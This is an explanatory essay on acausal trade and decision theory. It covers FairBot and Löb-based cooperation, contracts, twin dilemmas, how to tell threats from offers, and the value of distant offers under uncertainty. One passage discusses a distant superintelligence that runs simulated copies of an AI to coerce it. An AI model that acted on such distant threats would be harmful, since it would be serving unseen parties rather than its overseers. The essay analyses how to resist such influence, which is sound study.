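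Another way out is to compare code instead of running it. Several papers since the 1980s have independently proposed a program that gives if its opponent's code is identical to its own and takes otherwise. If one player submits this program, the other can do no better than to submit it too, since that earns $3 and anything else earns at most $1. However, an extra space in one copy makes both programs take, and two agents who have never been in contact can hardly agree on the exact text.

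Oesterheld's own solution is more robust. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, which he wrote with Emery Cooper and Vincent Conitzer, describes a program named ϵGroundedFairBot. The program gives without simulating its opponent with a small probability ϵ. Otherwise it simulates its opponent and gives only if the simulated opponent gives.

Suppose that ϵ is 0.05 and two copies meet. Each level of the nested simulation has a one in twenty chance of being the last, so each program runs an average of 19 nested simulations before one of them gives without looking. The program one level up then gives because its opponent gave, and so does the next, up to the real program. Both players end up with $3. A player who submits a program that always takes would get $1, plus $3 in the one case in twenty when the opponent gives without looking, for an average of $1.15.

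A target can't stop a distant party from running it, but it can decline at step 2 by not running the distant party, or at step 3 by doing the same thing whatever the run shows. A target that uses ϵGroundedFairBot gives with probability 1 to a party that always gives and with probability 0.05 to one that always takes. The party's policy therefore changes the target's probability of giving by 0.95, or by zero if the target ignores the result of the run.

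A copy of the target inside the distant party's simulation has the same evidence as the original, so the target can't be sure which of the two it is. If it is the copy, its answer causally affects what the distant party does, and even a causal decision theorist might have a reason to care about that. This gives the target another reason to respond, but it can still decline. If its policy is to ignore the distant party, it will do so in the simulation too, and the distant party will see a refusal.

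### Proof

Agents that simulate each other waste a lot of computation. *Acausal normalcy* argues that they could reach agreement much more efficiently by writing out arguments or formal proofs about each other.

The standard example is FairBot, a program that gives if it can prove that its opponent will give, and takes otherwise. (According to *Is there only one FairBot?*, the paper on a tournament between such programs cites Vladimir Slepnev as the source of FairBot.) When two FairBots meet, each finds a proof that the other will give, so both give. This is surprising because they seem to face the same regress as before, since each has to prove something about a program that is trying to prove something about it.

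They can do so because of a result in logic, Löb's theorem. Let ⊢ P mean that the proof system proves P, and let □P be the statement, within that system, that P has a proof. The theorem is:

If ⊢ □P → P, then ⊢ P.

By Löb's theorem, if the system can prove that P is true if it is provable (□P → P), then it can prove P. If it could prove □P → P for every P, it would therefore prove every statement, including the false ones.

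Let A be the statement that the first FairBot gives, and B the statement that the second does. By design, A is true exactly when □B is, and B is true exactly when □A is. Let P be the statement that both give. A proof of P would supply proofs of A and B. The proof of B would make the first FairBot give, and the proof of A would make the second give, so P would be true. This reasoning establishes ⊢ □P → P, and by Löb's theorem, ⊢ P. Each FairBot can therefore prove that the other will give, so both give.

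The argument depends only on what the two programs do, so their code can be quite different. If a FairBot meets a program that always takes, it will find no proof that the program gives, as long as the proof system is consistent, so the FairBot takes.

This FairBot has unlimited time to look for proofs, which no real agent has. Critch (2016) proved a version of Löb's theorem for agents that look only at proofs up to some length *k*. It isn't obvious that such a version should exist, because looking through every proof of up to *k* symbols takes vastly more than *k* steps, so a proof that short can't simply trace the other program's search. Critch's theorem is about a statement P(*k*) that depends on *k*. Roughly, if the system can prove that, for every *k*, P(*k*) is true whenever P(*k*) has a proof of at most *k* symbols, then the system can prove P(*k*) for every *k* above some threshold.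 Two FairBots with limited time will therefore give to each other if both search far enough. Oesterheld told Filan that they don't have to search equally far.

James Payor found a simpler route to the same kind of cooperation. Payor's lemma is:

If ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then ⊢ x.

*Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* explains it by letting x mean that everyone in a group cooperates. The group is trustworthy, in a special sense, if □x → x is true, so that it would cooperate if it verified that it was going to. The lemma assumes that the group will cooperate if it verifies that it is trustworthy. The proof takes six lines:

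| Line | In words | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. x → (□x → x) | If the group cooperates, it is trustworthy | True by logic alone |
| 2. □x → □(□x → x) | If the group verifies that it will cooperate, it verifies that it is trustworthy | From line 1 |
| 3. □(□x → x) → x | If the group verifies that it is trustworthy, it cooperates | Assumption |
| 4. □x → x | The group is trustworthy | From lines 2 and 3 |
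| 5. □(□x → x) | The group verifies that it is trustworthy | From line 4 |
| 6. x | The group cooperates | From lines 3 and 5 |

The proof needs only two rules about provability. If the system proves a statement, it can also prove that the statement is provable. And if an implication and its first half are both provable, so is its second half. In *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, Critch counts about six lines of logic for this proof, compared with about 18 for one that proves Löb's theorem first. He also turns the lemma into a strategy in which each agent checks that the group is trustworthy before joining in.

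This strategy may not be new. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* presented it in March 2026 as a different kind of FairBot, but a follow-up that July said in its title that the strategy "was just the original FairBot". *Is there only one FairBot?* also finds that the two conditions for cooperating are equivalent.

Payor's lemma could still be useful for agents with no contact, who would hardly ever have proofs about each other and would at best have probabilities. *Comparing Payor and Loeb* explains why Löb's theorem doesn't extend to probabilities. A person can be confident that her belief about x is accurate without thinking x likely, for example because she is sure that x is false. Cooperation based on Löb's theorem is also fragile, because a small difference in the strength of two agents' proof systems can break it. Payor's lemma looks more promising because it uses fewer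 rules. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* claims a version for probabilities, but its author adds a caveat and stands by "some of the core intuitions". It is therefore uncertain whether the proof route would work outside idealised games.

These proofs don't require the outcome to be good. Oesterheld points out that "cooperate" and "defect" are only labels, so two programs that each take if they can prove the other will take will both take, by the same argument that showed the FairBots would give. The same thing could happen with a threat. If a distant party threatens the target when it can prove that the target will pay, and the target pays when it can prove that the party will threaten it, then the party threatens and the target pays.

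The target's half of this arrangement is its policy of paying when it finds a proof. A commenter on *Comparing Payor and Loeb* proposes calling □x → x "hope for x", because it is a willingness to bring x about once one believes it. For bad outcomes, the commenter calls this "harmful fatalism". A target without that willingness won't pay however long it searches for proofs, even if it proves that the party will threaten it, so the proof that both will play their parts never gets started. The commenter also considers an agent that brings about not-x whenever it proves x. This prevents x from having a proof, but x might still come about for some other reason.

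A target that declines everything misses out on trade. Another program from the tournament, PrudentBot, gives only if it can prove that its opponent will give to it and that the opponent would take if it met a program that always takes. PrudentBot gives to FairBot, which gets $3. It takes when it meets a program that always gives, since that program would have given anyway, and the program gets nothing. A program that always takes gets $1. A target can avoid these losses by giving to agents that provably give, while never paying any that provably threaten it.

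### Contract

Simulation and proof both require the target to know a lot about the distant party. A commenter on LessWrong has proposed a route that requires less. The commenter argues that choosing an action is a poor way for one computation, A, to influence another, C, if C's reasoning doesn't already depend on A, because C will do the same thing whatever A does. But C's reasoning may depend on a third computation, D, and A can base its reasoning on D as well.

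The route has these steps:

1. C lets D's results guide what it does.
2. A, which wants to influence C, also lets D's results guide what it does.
3. D's results now have consequences through A's actions, which gives D an incentive to take A into account.
4. D's results also change what C does.

This gives D influence over both A and C, and they coordinate through it. The commenter calls D a contract, or an adjudicator if it is an agent that makes its own decisions.

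For the two traders whose regions were worth 1 unit to themselves and 10 to each other, D could be a short program that receives a description of two sets of goals and returns a plan for each region. If each trader's plan serves the other's goals and both follow their plans, each gets 10 units instead of 1. Each trader only has to understand D, not simulate the other trader, and D could be simple enough for both to understand completely.

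Another participant in the discussion was unconvinced and offered a case in which civilisation has started to split into regions that can no longer affect each other. In a region that split off long ago, an Omega will donate $1 million to charity if you burn $1,000, and only $1,000 if you don't. The participant asked how a charitable person would know that this "giant messy agent" will follow the contract instead of laughing at her for burning her money. People who deal with each other repeatedly can check which contract the other side has proposed, but agents with no contact can't.

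The first commenter replied that each agent only has to follow the contract. The contract itself has to account for who else follows it, which it can do for a whole class of agents without detailed information about any of them. The commenter added that a large agent's reason for running a small computation doesn't matter, because 23 + 17 is 40 whoever works it out. The objector found this too abstract.

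The point about addition is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection. It shows that D returns the same result everywhere, not that anybody acts on that result. A charitable person could understand D perfectly and still have no idea whether Omega follows it. Contracts reduce what she needs to know about Omega's reasoning, but she still needs some reason to think that Omega follows D.

A target can decline at step 2 by not letting D guide it. This is closer to everyday consent than anything in the first two routes, because the target has to give D some authority over its actions before D has produced a result. The arrangement would be useless if each agent followed D only when it liked the answer. In the discussion of *Comparing Payor and Loeb*, a commenter compares joining a coalition of this kind to signing an assurance contract, in which people promise to fund a project if enough others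 promise too. Signing such a contract is easier than donating unconditionally. The commenter thinks the decision that matters is whether to commit to a contract, not whether to ignore its results afterwards.

Even here, the target need not have agreed deliberately, since a programmer could have built obedience to D into it.

### Likeness

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two agents who ignore each other still seem able to affect each other's choices significantly. This appears to be a counterexample to the LessWrong commenter's claim that acting is always a poor way to influence a computation that ignores you.

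In the version discussed in *Can you control the past?*, a deterministic AI system and its exact copy face the same choice in separate places, with exactly the same inputs. The first twin's winnings are:

| | Second twin cooperates | Second twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| First twin cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| First twin defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Causal decision theorists defect to take the extra $1,000, as they take it in Newcomb's problem. Evidential and functional decision theorists cooperate, because the twins will certainly make the same choice.

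Similarity between twins is the hardest case for the claim that acausal influence requires consent. Neither twin simulates the other, proves anything about it or follows a contract with it. A target can decline those routes if it stops running models, stops acting on proofs or disregards the contract, but it can't stop being similar to its twin. Suppose it decides to have nothing to do with its twin and defects on principle. Its twin does the same for the same reasons, so the target's refusal is evidence that its twin has also refused. Each gets $999,000 less than if both had cooperated.

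Could the target break the match by tossing a coin? If each twin has its own coin, their actions will differ half the time. All four outcomes in the table are then equally likely, so each twin can expect

(1,000,000 + 0 + 1,001,000 + 1,000) ÷ 4 = $500,500.

That is about half of what they would get by cooperating. The twins are also still acting alike, since both decided to toss a coin.

A sceptic can reply that the twins' choices match because the same program produces both, not because either twin influences the other. If someone secretly replaced the second twin with a different program, the first would still act the same way, so its action doesn't depend on the other agent's policy.

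Functional decision theorists would object to this test, in which someone alters one twin and leaves the other alone. They ask instead what would happen if the program the twins share returned a different answer, in which case both twins would act differently. Which of these changes should the first twin consider when deciding what to do?

Logic alone doesn't settle the matter, as a commenter on *Can you control the past?* argues. Imagine visiting one of the twins after both have defected. You could tell it that if it had cooperated, its twin would have cooperated too and it would have received $1 million. You could also tell it that if it had cooperated, its twin would still have defected and it would have received nothing. The commenter thinks that both statements are formally provable. The program is deterministic and is known to defect on these inputs, so supposing that it cooperated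 leads to a contradiction, and anything follows from a contradiction. To choose between the two statements, one needs a view about which facts to hold fixed, and that is exactly what decision theorists disagree about. (The same gap makes it hard to say how strong the connection is between agents that are only partly alike.)

The sceptic's reply is still mostly right. The dependence between the twins is symmetrical, so we have no more reason to say that the first influences the second than that the second influences the first. Neither twin can use their likeness to exploit the other. If one defected in the hope that the other would cooperate, the other would defect for the same reason. A distant party that wants to gain by making the target worse off needs the target to act on reasons different from its own, but an exact twin in the same situation always acts on the same reasons.

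Likeness can still matter despite this reply. If evidential or functional decision theorists are right, the first twin should take the match into account. The match exists whether or not that twin has agreed to anything, so a distant agent's choice can be connected to the target's without the target's consent. The narrower claim that a distant party's plans can't change what an unresponsive target does still holds.

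Most distant parties would resemble a target only partly, which gives the target more room to decline their influence. An agent can use its likeness to others only by reasoning about acausal influence and acting on its conclusions. Suppose a distant party gives money to charity out of kindness. Its choice may be connected to the choices of other kind agents, but it would have given anyway, so it isn't using the connection. Now suppose it gives *because* it expects similar agents to do likewise. This decision is connected mainly to the decisions of agents that also reason about acausal influence. If the target gives such reasoning no weight, it differs from the distant party in the respect that matters, and the party can't use their remaining similarities to change what the target does. A target that is an exact copy of the distant party doesn't have this option, since it ignores such reasoning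 only if the party does.

### Refusing to model the distant party

A target might also try to decline by not thinking about the distant party at all, since it can't simulate or prove anything about an agent it has never considered. In a race to commit first, an agent might have a strategic reason to avoid working out what the other would do, because it could otherwise end up adapting to the other's commitments.

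People disagree about whether a capable reasoner could keep refusing to consider that it might be in a simulation. One argument on LessWrong concerned a distant superintelligence that runs a trillion copies of an Earth-based AI system, so that the AI concludes it is probably one of the copies and at the superintelligence's mercy. One participant argued that this kind of threat makes no sense, because the AI could not know that the superintelligence exists or what it wants. Another suspected the first of practising an "epistemic exclusion", a refusal to consider whether we live in a simulation. The second participant wrote that people may do this if they wish, but that nobody should expect advanced AI systems to do so by default, because most intelligent people find Nick Bostrom's simulation argument at least somewhat convincing and a more capable reasoner probably would too.

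The first participant denied ruling anything out. They accepted that living in a simulation was possible, and that if simulated copies of an AI outnumbered the original, it would be rational for the AI to take that into account. But they said it made no sense to suppose that a party that can't communicate could somehow make its demands known.

A capable reasoner could arrive at the subject of acausal trade from many directions. If it estimates how likely it is to be in a simulation, it will naturally go on to ask who would run the simulation and why. It might also need to understand the idea of distant threats to predict people who take them seriously. To avoid the subject reliably, it would have to recognise it, which requires a rough description of what it is avoiding. Such a reasoner would therefore find it hard to exclude the subject completely and permanently, especially if it is curious.

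The target can exclude less than this. It can accept that distant parties might exist, and a particular party's plans still won't affect the target if it never works out what that party would do. People leave most questions alone, usually because they don't expect the answers to change what they do.

A target that does work this out can still refuse to act on it, as the steadfast target did, so an exclusion is only one way to protect itself. An exclusion also gives up a lot, because a target that never thinks about distant parties can't trade with them.

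Thinking too much about a distant party can also hinder trade. An evidential decision theorist gives because her giving is evidence that the other agent will give. If she works out what the other agent will do before she chooses, her choice is no longer evidence about it, and she loses her reason to give. She might therefore want to stop modelling a trading partner at some point in order to trade with it. The LessWrong commenter who proposed contracts thinks she needn't worry, because the contract's uncertainty about the two agents matters more than hers, and she can still control how her actions depend on what the contract decides. This argument relies on updateless reasoning, which an evidential decision theorist doesn't use.

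Exact twins can't get into this position, because a twin would have to finish making its own decision before it could work out what the other will do. Refusing to think about each other doesn't stop their choices from matching, because if one twin refuses, so does the other.

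## When a distant offer is worth accepting

A target that can ignore a distant party still has to decide when to do so. The obvious policy is to accept good offers and refuse threats, but that requires telling them apart, which is hard because the same plan can be either.

The *baseline* is the outcome that would have happened if the two parties had not dealt with each other. An *offer* is a plan to make the target better off than the baseline if it complies, and a *threat* is a plan to make the target worse off than the baseline unless it complies.

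Suppose that a distant party controls a region the target cares about. If the target spends 4 units on the party's project, the party will fill the region with things worth 10 units to the target. Otherwise it will leave the region empty. The target therefore ends up with 10 − 4 = 6 if it complies and 0 if it refuses. Whether this is good news depends on what the region would have held anyway:

| Worth of the region under the baseline | Complying leaves the target | Refusing leaves the target | The plan is |
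|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 better off | No worse off | An offer |
| 5 | 1 better off | 5 worse off | Both |
| 10 | 4 worse off | 10 worse off | A threat |

A target that knows only its two payoffs, 6 and 0, cannot tell which row it is in.

### Whether blackmail is a real category

Nesov's *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* (2010) asks whether blackmail is a basic concept in decision theory or just a label for demands that provoke a certain feeling, as rudeness does. People usually have some idea of a default, in which everyone leaves everyone else alone. In blackmail, another agent's decision leaves you with two options that are both worse than the default, and the blackmailer prefers one of them. In ordinary bargaining, the default is worse for you than the deals available. (By this definition the middle row of the table isn't blackmail, since complying leaves the target slightly better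 off.)

Nesov's difficulty is that once somebody has decided to blackmail you, the default outcome can no longer happen, so it seems odd that it should affect which of the remaining outcomes you choose. But if you ignore the default, you can't distinguish refraining from harm from doing good, and you would have to count someone's not blowing up your car as a favor.

His hypothesis is that "blackmail" is how it feels when your mind has already concluded, by a process you don't understand, that you shouldn't cooperate. If he is right, "don't respond to blackmail" is not very useful advice, because most of the difficulty is in deciding which demands to call blackmail.

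Stuart Armstrong ran into the same problem in *Duller blackmail definitions* (2013). He considers someone who commits to doing X unless you do Y, even though X is against that person's own interests. If X is publishing letters that would embarrass you both and Y is paying for them, this is textbook blackmail. But suppose instead that the person owns a trinket you want, which they value at £9, and they commit to rejecting every offer of £10 or less. This has the same form but looks like ordinary haggling.

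One reader replied that the threat to publish leaves the victim worse off whether or not she pays, while a buyer who declines the trinket is no worse off than before. Armstrong answered that the buyer is still worse off than if the seller hadn't committed to rejecting low offers. He also imagined two ways of collecting taxes. In one, the police protect taxpayers from criminals, and in the other they wreck the shops of people who don't pay. He thought paying or not paying could lead to the same futures in both, and only the baseline differed. He had been hoping to find a difference between threats and offers that didn't involve the baseline.

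Another reader suggested treating both cases as disputes over how to divide a gain. If the buyer values the trinket at £1,000, selling it creates £991 of value, with no obvious way to share it. (An even split would put the price at £504.50.) Now suppose the blackmailer would pay £200 to keep the letters private and the victim would pay £1,000. Destroying the letters is then worth £1,200 more to the two of them than publishing. The obvious division is for the blackmailer to destroy the letters for nothing and for each to keep their own benefit from privacy, so a blackmailer who demands money is trying to get more than that share.

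A third reader concluded that we call something blackmail when we have decided to reject an unfair split. The model is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and neither gets anything if the other rejects the proposal. Nesov found this answer satisfactory. It explains why haggling can come to feel like extortion as the price rises, but it still depends on a baseline. Destroying the letters for free seems the obvious division only because we assume that the victim was entitled to her privacy before the demand.

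### Choosing a baseline

In everyday life, the baseline is often what would have happened if the other person had never got in touch. That baseline is useless here because a distant party never gets in touch.

Some people choose a moral baseline instead. If a bystander will pull a drowning child out of a pond only for $1,000, he seems to be extorting the money, even though he would just do nothing if you refused, because he should save the child for free. A moral baseline is a sensible way to decide whether someone has wronged you. It is less helpful for predicting a distant party, which might have different ideas about what it owes to others.

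The best baseline for the target's purposes, proposed in a comment on Nesov's post, is what the other party would have done if it had thought the target didn't respond to incentives. The bystander's demand for $1,000 is a threat if he would have rescued the child anyway, and an offer, though a contemptible one, if he would have walked on.

Another comment attempts a definition based only on preferences. Suppose a party wants the target to do D rather than C. It announces that it will do B if the target does D, and A if the target does C. The target prefers B to A.

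- If the party would prefer to do A for its own sake, then B is a reward that costs it something, and the plan is an offer.
- If the party would prefer to do B for its own sake, then A is a punishment that costs it something, and the plan is a threat.

This definition implicitly includes a default, because what the party prefers for its own sake is what it would do if it couldn't change the target's choice.

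Some results of this test are surprising. A man who enjoys blowing up cars and wants $10,000 to spare yours is making an offer. That is the right classification for someone deciding whether to pay, because he would blow up the car even of a person who never pays anybody. The owner of the trinket is making a threat when he refuses £9.50, since refusing costs him 50p. A state that goes to the expense of punishing criminals is also making a threat, and one reader objected that the definition turns punishment into blackmail. But punishment may be entirely justified, so "threat" in this sense is not a moral verdict.

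A more worrying problem is that if targets accept offers and refuse threats, a party can gain by becoming the kind of agent that enjoys doing harm, because its threats will then pass as offers. The commenter who proposed the baseline saw this and replied that the party wouldn't have changed itself unless it had expected targets to respond, so the target should ask what the party would have done before it changed. This is reasonable in principle, but a target that can only guess at a distant party's character will find it even harder to guess at its history.

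Whether an offer is worth accepting can depend on the baseline, meaning what each party would get without an agreement. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) studies agents in a very large universe who help achieve each other's goals because doing so is evidence that similar agents elsewhere will do the same. Nobody negotiates, so it isn't clear what would count as failing to agree. In one example, two players get 3 each if both pursue their own interests, but the second player could instead take an action that lowers his own payoff to 2 and the first player's to −3.

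Treutlein uses the Nash bargaining solution, the outcome that maximises the product of the two players' gains over the baseline. If the baseline is 3 each, the solution gives them 4 each. If the baseline is the outcome in which the second player carries out his threat, the solution gives the first player 2.5 and the second 4.75. (Treutlein reports the gains over the baseline, which are 5.5 and 2.75.) The first player then does worse than if there had been no bargain. Treutlein thinks it reasonable to assume that rational agents would refuse a baseline that somebody had set by threatening them.

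### What an offer is worth

Suppose the target has decided that a plan is an offer. Complying costs *k*, and the target hopes that the distant party will do something worth *V*. Let *p*₁ be the probability that the party does it if the target complies, and *p*₀ the probability that it does it if the target doesn't. Complying is worth *p*₁*V* − *k* and refusing is worth *p*₀*V*, so the target should accept if

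*V* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀) > *k*.

A LessWrong post about disagreements between agents describes an agent who puts these probabilities at 0.9 and 0.3. With *V* = 10 and *k* = 4, as in the plan for filling the region, accepting is worth 0.9 × 10 − 4 = 5 and refusing is worth 0.3 × 10 = 3. Accepting is better because the probability is 0.6 higher if the target accepts, and 0.6 × 10 = 6 is more than 4.

Now suppose a second estimator puts the probabilities at 0.9 and 0.8. She is just as confident that the party will deliver if the target complies, but she thinks it will probably deliver even if the target refuses. Her difference is 0.1, and since 0.1 × 10 = 1 is less than 4, she must decline. A target that considered only how likely the party was to keep its side of the bargain would miss the reason to decline.

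The meaning of *p*₁ − *p*₀ depends on the decision theory. For a causal decision theorist who can't affect the party, it is always zero, so she never gives anything up for the offer. An evidential decision theorist compares the party's likely behaviour given each of her acts, and a functional decision theorist compares it given each output of her decision procedure. An updateless agent uses the probabilities from before its observations, which is why it pays Omega.

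The target needs a difference of at least *k* ÷ *V*. For the two traders whose resources were worth 1 unit to themselves and 10 to each other, this is only 0.1. Trades with smaller relative gains require a much larger difference. One LessWrong commenter imagines two agents who are each half as efficient at making what they want themselves as at making what the other wants. If both trade, each gets 1 instead of 0.5. An agent that keeps its own resources while the other gives gets 1.5. *V* is therefore 1 and *k* is 0.5, so each agent should give only if its giving makes the other more than 50 percentage points more likely to give. A fairly strong connection between them wouldn't be enough, even though trade would double what both get.

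Even when a target should accept a given price, it might not want predictors to expect it to accept every price it could bear. A party that expected this of the first estimator could ask for 5.9 units instead of 4, and she would still be slightly better off accepting. In the discussion of his post, Armstrong imagines a seller who owns a bauble that will save your civilisation and won't accept less than 99.9% of everything the civilisation is worth. Yudkowsky replied that this is a problem of dividing the gains from trade. If there is a fair division that both sides can recognise, he thinks the rational policy is probably to refuse anything noticeably worse. The pricing rule therefore sets only the most a target should pay. The target still needs a policy for which prices to accept below that limit, and very high prices raise the same issues as threats.

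### Disagreements about the strength of the connection

The two estimators agree on *V* and *k*, and they agree that both should use evidential decision theory. They disagree only about how much the target's act reveals about an agent neither can observe. According to the LessWrong post, researchers on acausal trade have often been in this position.

The post describes a coalition of two agents deciding whether to spend a few resources on making paperclips. They hope that a paperclip-making AI in some unreachable region will spend a few of its own resources on human happiness. One thinks their choice is strong evidence of what the AI will choose, and the other thinks it is weak evidence.

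The coalition can't find out which estimator is right. Each estimate covers two cases, one in which the coalition acts and one in which it doesn't, and only one of these will ever be real. If the coalition acts, both estimators assign a probability of 0.9 to the AI's helping. Nothing the coalition could learn about the AI would then favour either estimator, because they disagree only about what would have happened otherwise. If the coalition doesn't act, the estimators' predictions differ, at 0.3 and 0.8, but the coalition can't see the AI, and the moment for choosing has passed. Medical researchers face a similar problem with a single patient, and they get around it by giving a drug to some patients and withholding it from others. The coalition can't do this because it has only one choice to make and one AI to make it about.

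Learning the AI's choice in advance would not help either, because an evidential decision theorist would then have no reason to trade. The post sets this problem aside by assuming the AI is too complicated for the agents to work out.

The post considers three remedies. The agents could look for another trade that they agree on, which the author finds boring. They could also average their estimates. With equal weights, the average of 0.6 and 0.1 is 0.35, and the coalition declines because 3.5 is less than 4. If they count the first estimator twice, the average rises to about 0.43, and they accept because 4.3 is more than 4. Averaging settles the matter only if they can agree on the weights, and they have no record of past successes to base those weights on.

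The author prefers the third remedy, which is to compare the rules of thumb behind the estimates. Each agent reached its estimate by applying general rules of thumb, which also produce predictions about questions whose answers the agents can check. The agents could apply both sets of rules to many such questions, see which set predicts better, and trust that set about the AI as well.

The model for this is a *logical inductor*, an idealised reasoner containing many simple traders that bet on mathematical statements. Traders that bet well gain influence over the reasoner's beliefs. Two such agents could pick out their most successful traders and pool those traders' bets. Putting all the traders into a single inductor, along with everything either agent has observed, would be more thorough but take much more computation. It would be more thorough because a trader might have looked good only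 because the others in its original inductor were poor.

I think this method is better than averaging, but the post acknowledges that it relies on generalisation. An agent may be very good at predicting the results of calculations without knowing how the choices of distant strangers depend on hers. The post also acknowledges that the method can defeat itself, because training habits of reasoning for long enough may reveal the fact that the agents need to remain ignorant of. It claims only that there is probably nothing better, since beliefs about what would have happened have no direct ground truth. If so, one careful agent could keep accepting an offer that another keeps refusing, and neither could show that the other was mistaken.

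### Partners who might not exist

So far the target has known there is somebody to trade with. Armstrong's *Acausal trade: Introduction* (2017) sets out a simple model without this assumption. There are *N* rooms, and each has some probability of containing an agent. Agents act only in their own rooms, never meet, and may be unsure what the others want or how many rooms there are. An agent can give up some of what it values to produce something that another agent values.

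Armstrong assumes that the number of rooms is finite and that a fair deal benefits both sides equally. He also rules out bargains made before anyone exists. An agent in this model owes nothing to the goals it might have had, and it helps others only in exchange for help.

Suppose two agents in separate rooms can each benefit the other, at a loss to themselves that grows as they give more. An agent that has already given *x* units of benefit loses *x* per unit for giving slightly more. Suppose first that both agents certainly exist and reason alike, so that whatever one gives, the other gives too. It makes sense for them to keep giving until the loss per extra unit equals the benefit received in return, which happens at *x* = 1. By then each has lost ½ and received 1, for a net gain of ½.

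Now let *q* be the probability that the other agent exists. A matching unit from the other room is worth only *q* on average, so each agent stops giving when the cost per unit reaches *q*. It has then paid *q*²/2. With probability *q* there is a partner, who gives *q* in return, so the agent can expect to receive *q*² and gain

*q*² − *q*²/2 = *q*²/2.

| Probability that the partner exists | Each agent gives | It pays | It expects to receive | Expected gain |
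|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.005 |

When *q* falls by half, a partner is half as likely to exist, and any partner that does exist gives half as much because it has the same doubts. The gain therefore falls to a quarter, an effect Armstrong calls the "double decrease".

Treutlein argues that other doubts work the same way, including whether the partner is similar enough or has a suitable decision theory. For example, suppose there is an even chance that the other room is occupied, and an even chance that anyone in it reasons in the required way. Then *q* is effectively 0.25, and the expected gain is about 0.03 instead of 0.5.

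The decline isn't always so steep. Treutlein compares two ways in which resources might turn into value for agents of two types, each with its own goals. In one, value grows with the square root of the resources. In the other, it grows with their logarithm, so that the first small share matters enormously and further shares matter much less. Using his formulas, with a billion units of resources in the logarithmic case, cooperation improves on everyone's pursuing their own goals by these amounts:

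| Probability that another agent is of the other type | Square-root value | Logarithmic value |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 93% |
| 25% | 5.4% | 30% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 9.4% |

So an agent that would be nearly satisfied with a small share of a distant region has much more reason to trade under uncertainty than one that always wants more. Both columns depend on strong assumptions, including that all the agents begin with the same prior beliefs about who exists. Treutlein warns that dropping this assumption could reduce the gains further or break the analysis.

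### Trades that rely on information alone

Some people think this makes acausal trade sound more exotic than it is. A LessWrong essay from 2026 proposes replacing the distinction between causal and acausal trades with one between "interaction-based" and "information-based" trades. In an ordinary trade, the parties interact twice, first to agree on terms and later to check that each has done its part. But people sometimes trade without one of these interactions, and the essay suggests that an acausal trade is a trade without either.

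In the main example, a student of history learns of a vanished civilisation whose people cared deeply about having apples in particular places. They were willing to give to charity in exchange, and they wanted their wishes carried out after they were gone. The student concludes that their descendants probably still exist and would send $50 to her favourite charity if she put an apple in the right spot. She isn't certain, but an apple is cheap, so she puts one there.

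The essay defends such trades on the grounds that every trade is a gamble. A shopper can't be sure that a seller will deliver, so she discounts the value of the goods by the chance that they won't arrive. A large enough prize can be worth pursuing even if it is very unlikely. The essay accepts that, by the same reasoning, prayer would be a good bet if its expected rewards were worth the trouble. It also points out that copies of an AI system would be natural partners for such trades, because each would already have a good model of the other.

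One reader liked the framing but thought the example left out the difficult part. The descendants will eventually look for the apple, so it causes their donation in the ordinary way, even if the student can't contact them or check on them. If the two sides were in separate universes, no one would ever look. The partner would donate because it expected an apple, and would presumably donate whether or not she put one there, so it's unclear why she should.

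This objection is about *p*₀. Suppose giving up the apple costs her $1 and the donation is worth $50 to her. If the descendants will look, she might put the probability of a donation at 0.5 if she gives up the apple and 0 if she eats it. Giving it up then has an expected gain of $25, which is well worth $1. If nobody will look, the probability might be 0.5 in both cases, so giving up the apple gains her nothing and she should eat it. The reader acknowledged that a partner's expectations might depend on what she really does, and noted that this returns to the more controversial parts of decision theory.

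The essay replies that you can trade with a partner who will act if and only if you do, whether or not you call the relationship causal. That is true, and the pricing rule requires exactly this dependence. But the reply assumes that the dependence exists, and the student's example supports that assumption only because it contains a causal link.

Armstrong (2019), in *"Fully" acausal trade*, draws a related distinction between a copy of yourself in the next room, which you will interact with after you have both decided, and one in the next universe, which you will never interact with. He calls only the second case "fully acausal", and reports that his method for preventing acausal trade works there but fails when the copy is in the next room. A commenter thought the underlying phenomenon was the same in both cases. That may be true for exact copies, which match whether or not they ever meet,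 but it isn't true for the apple case, which depends entirely on the later inspection.

A second critic of the 2026 essay argued that the student knows far too much, because someone dealing with a truly distant party knows only what she can deduce from her general picture of the universe. The critic thinks that civilisations that care about apples might make up one in 10¹⁰⁰ of the possibilities or fewer, and that none of them would know which charity she prefers. On this view, working out which of them to please isn't worth even a moment's thought. The figure is a guess, and a target with very similar copies elsewhere would have a firmer basis for its estimates. But the essay's argument that large prizes can still matter after heavy discounting requires some limit on the discount, and the essay doesn't give one.

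### The cost of refusing everything

Given all these difficulties, a target might prefer to behave as though there were no distant parties at all. This would protect it from acting on threats, and it would save the effort of estimating baselines and probabilities. The cost is whatever it could have gained from prediction and trade. In the standard cases, that can be a lot:

| Case | Ignores all distant influence | Refuses only threats |
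|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, with a 99% accurate predictor | $11,000 on average | $990,000 on average |
| Prisoner's dilemma against an exact twin | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| The two traders | 1 unit | 10 units |
| Counterfactual mugging, judged before the toss | $0 | $4,950 on average |

None of these cases involves a threat when the baseline is what the other party would do if it couldn't influence the target. Newcomb's predictor and Omega put up money they could have kept, and each trader gives up something it could have used. A target that refuses only threats can therefore keep every gain in the right-hand column, provided it is willing to pay Omega after losing the coin toss.

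At least one worked-out theory supports such a policy without needing a special exception for blackmail. Functional decision theory secures the gains in Newcomb's problem and the twin case, and it also recommends defying the blackmailer described in *On Functional Decision Theory*.

The selective policy also has drawbacks. The target has to think about distant parties to sort their plans into offers and threats, and it will sometimes sort them wrongly. Take the party that fills a region with goods worth 10 units in return for 4. If the region would otherwise have been empty, the plan is an offer, and a target that mistakes it for a threat refuses and loses a net gain of 6. If the region would have been full anyway, the plan is a threat, and a target that mistakes it for an offer gives up 4 for something it might have had for nothing and encourages the party to try again.

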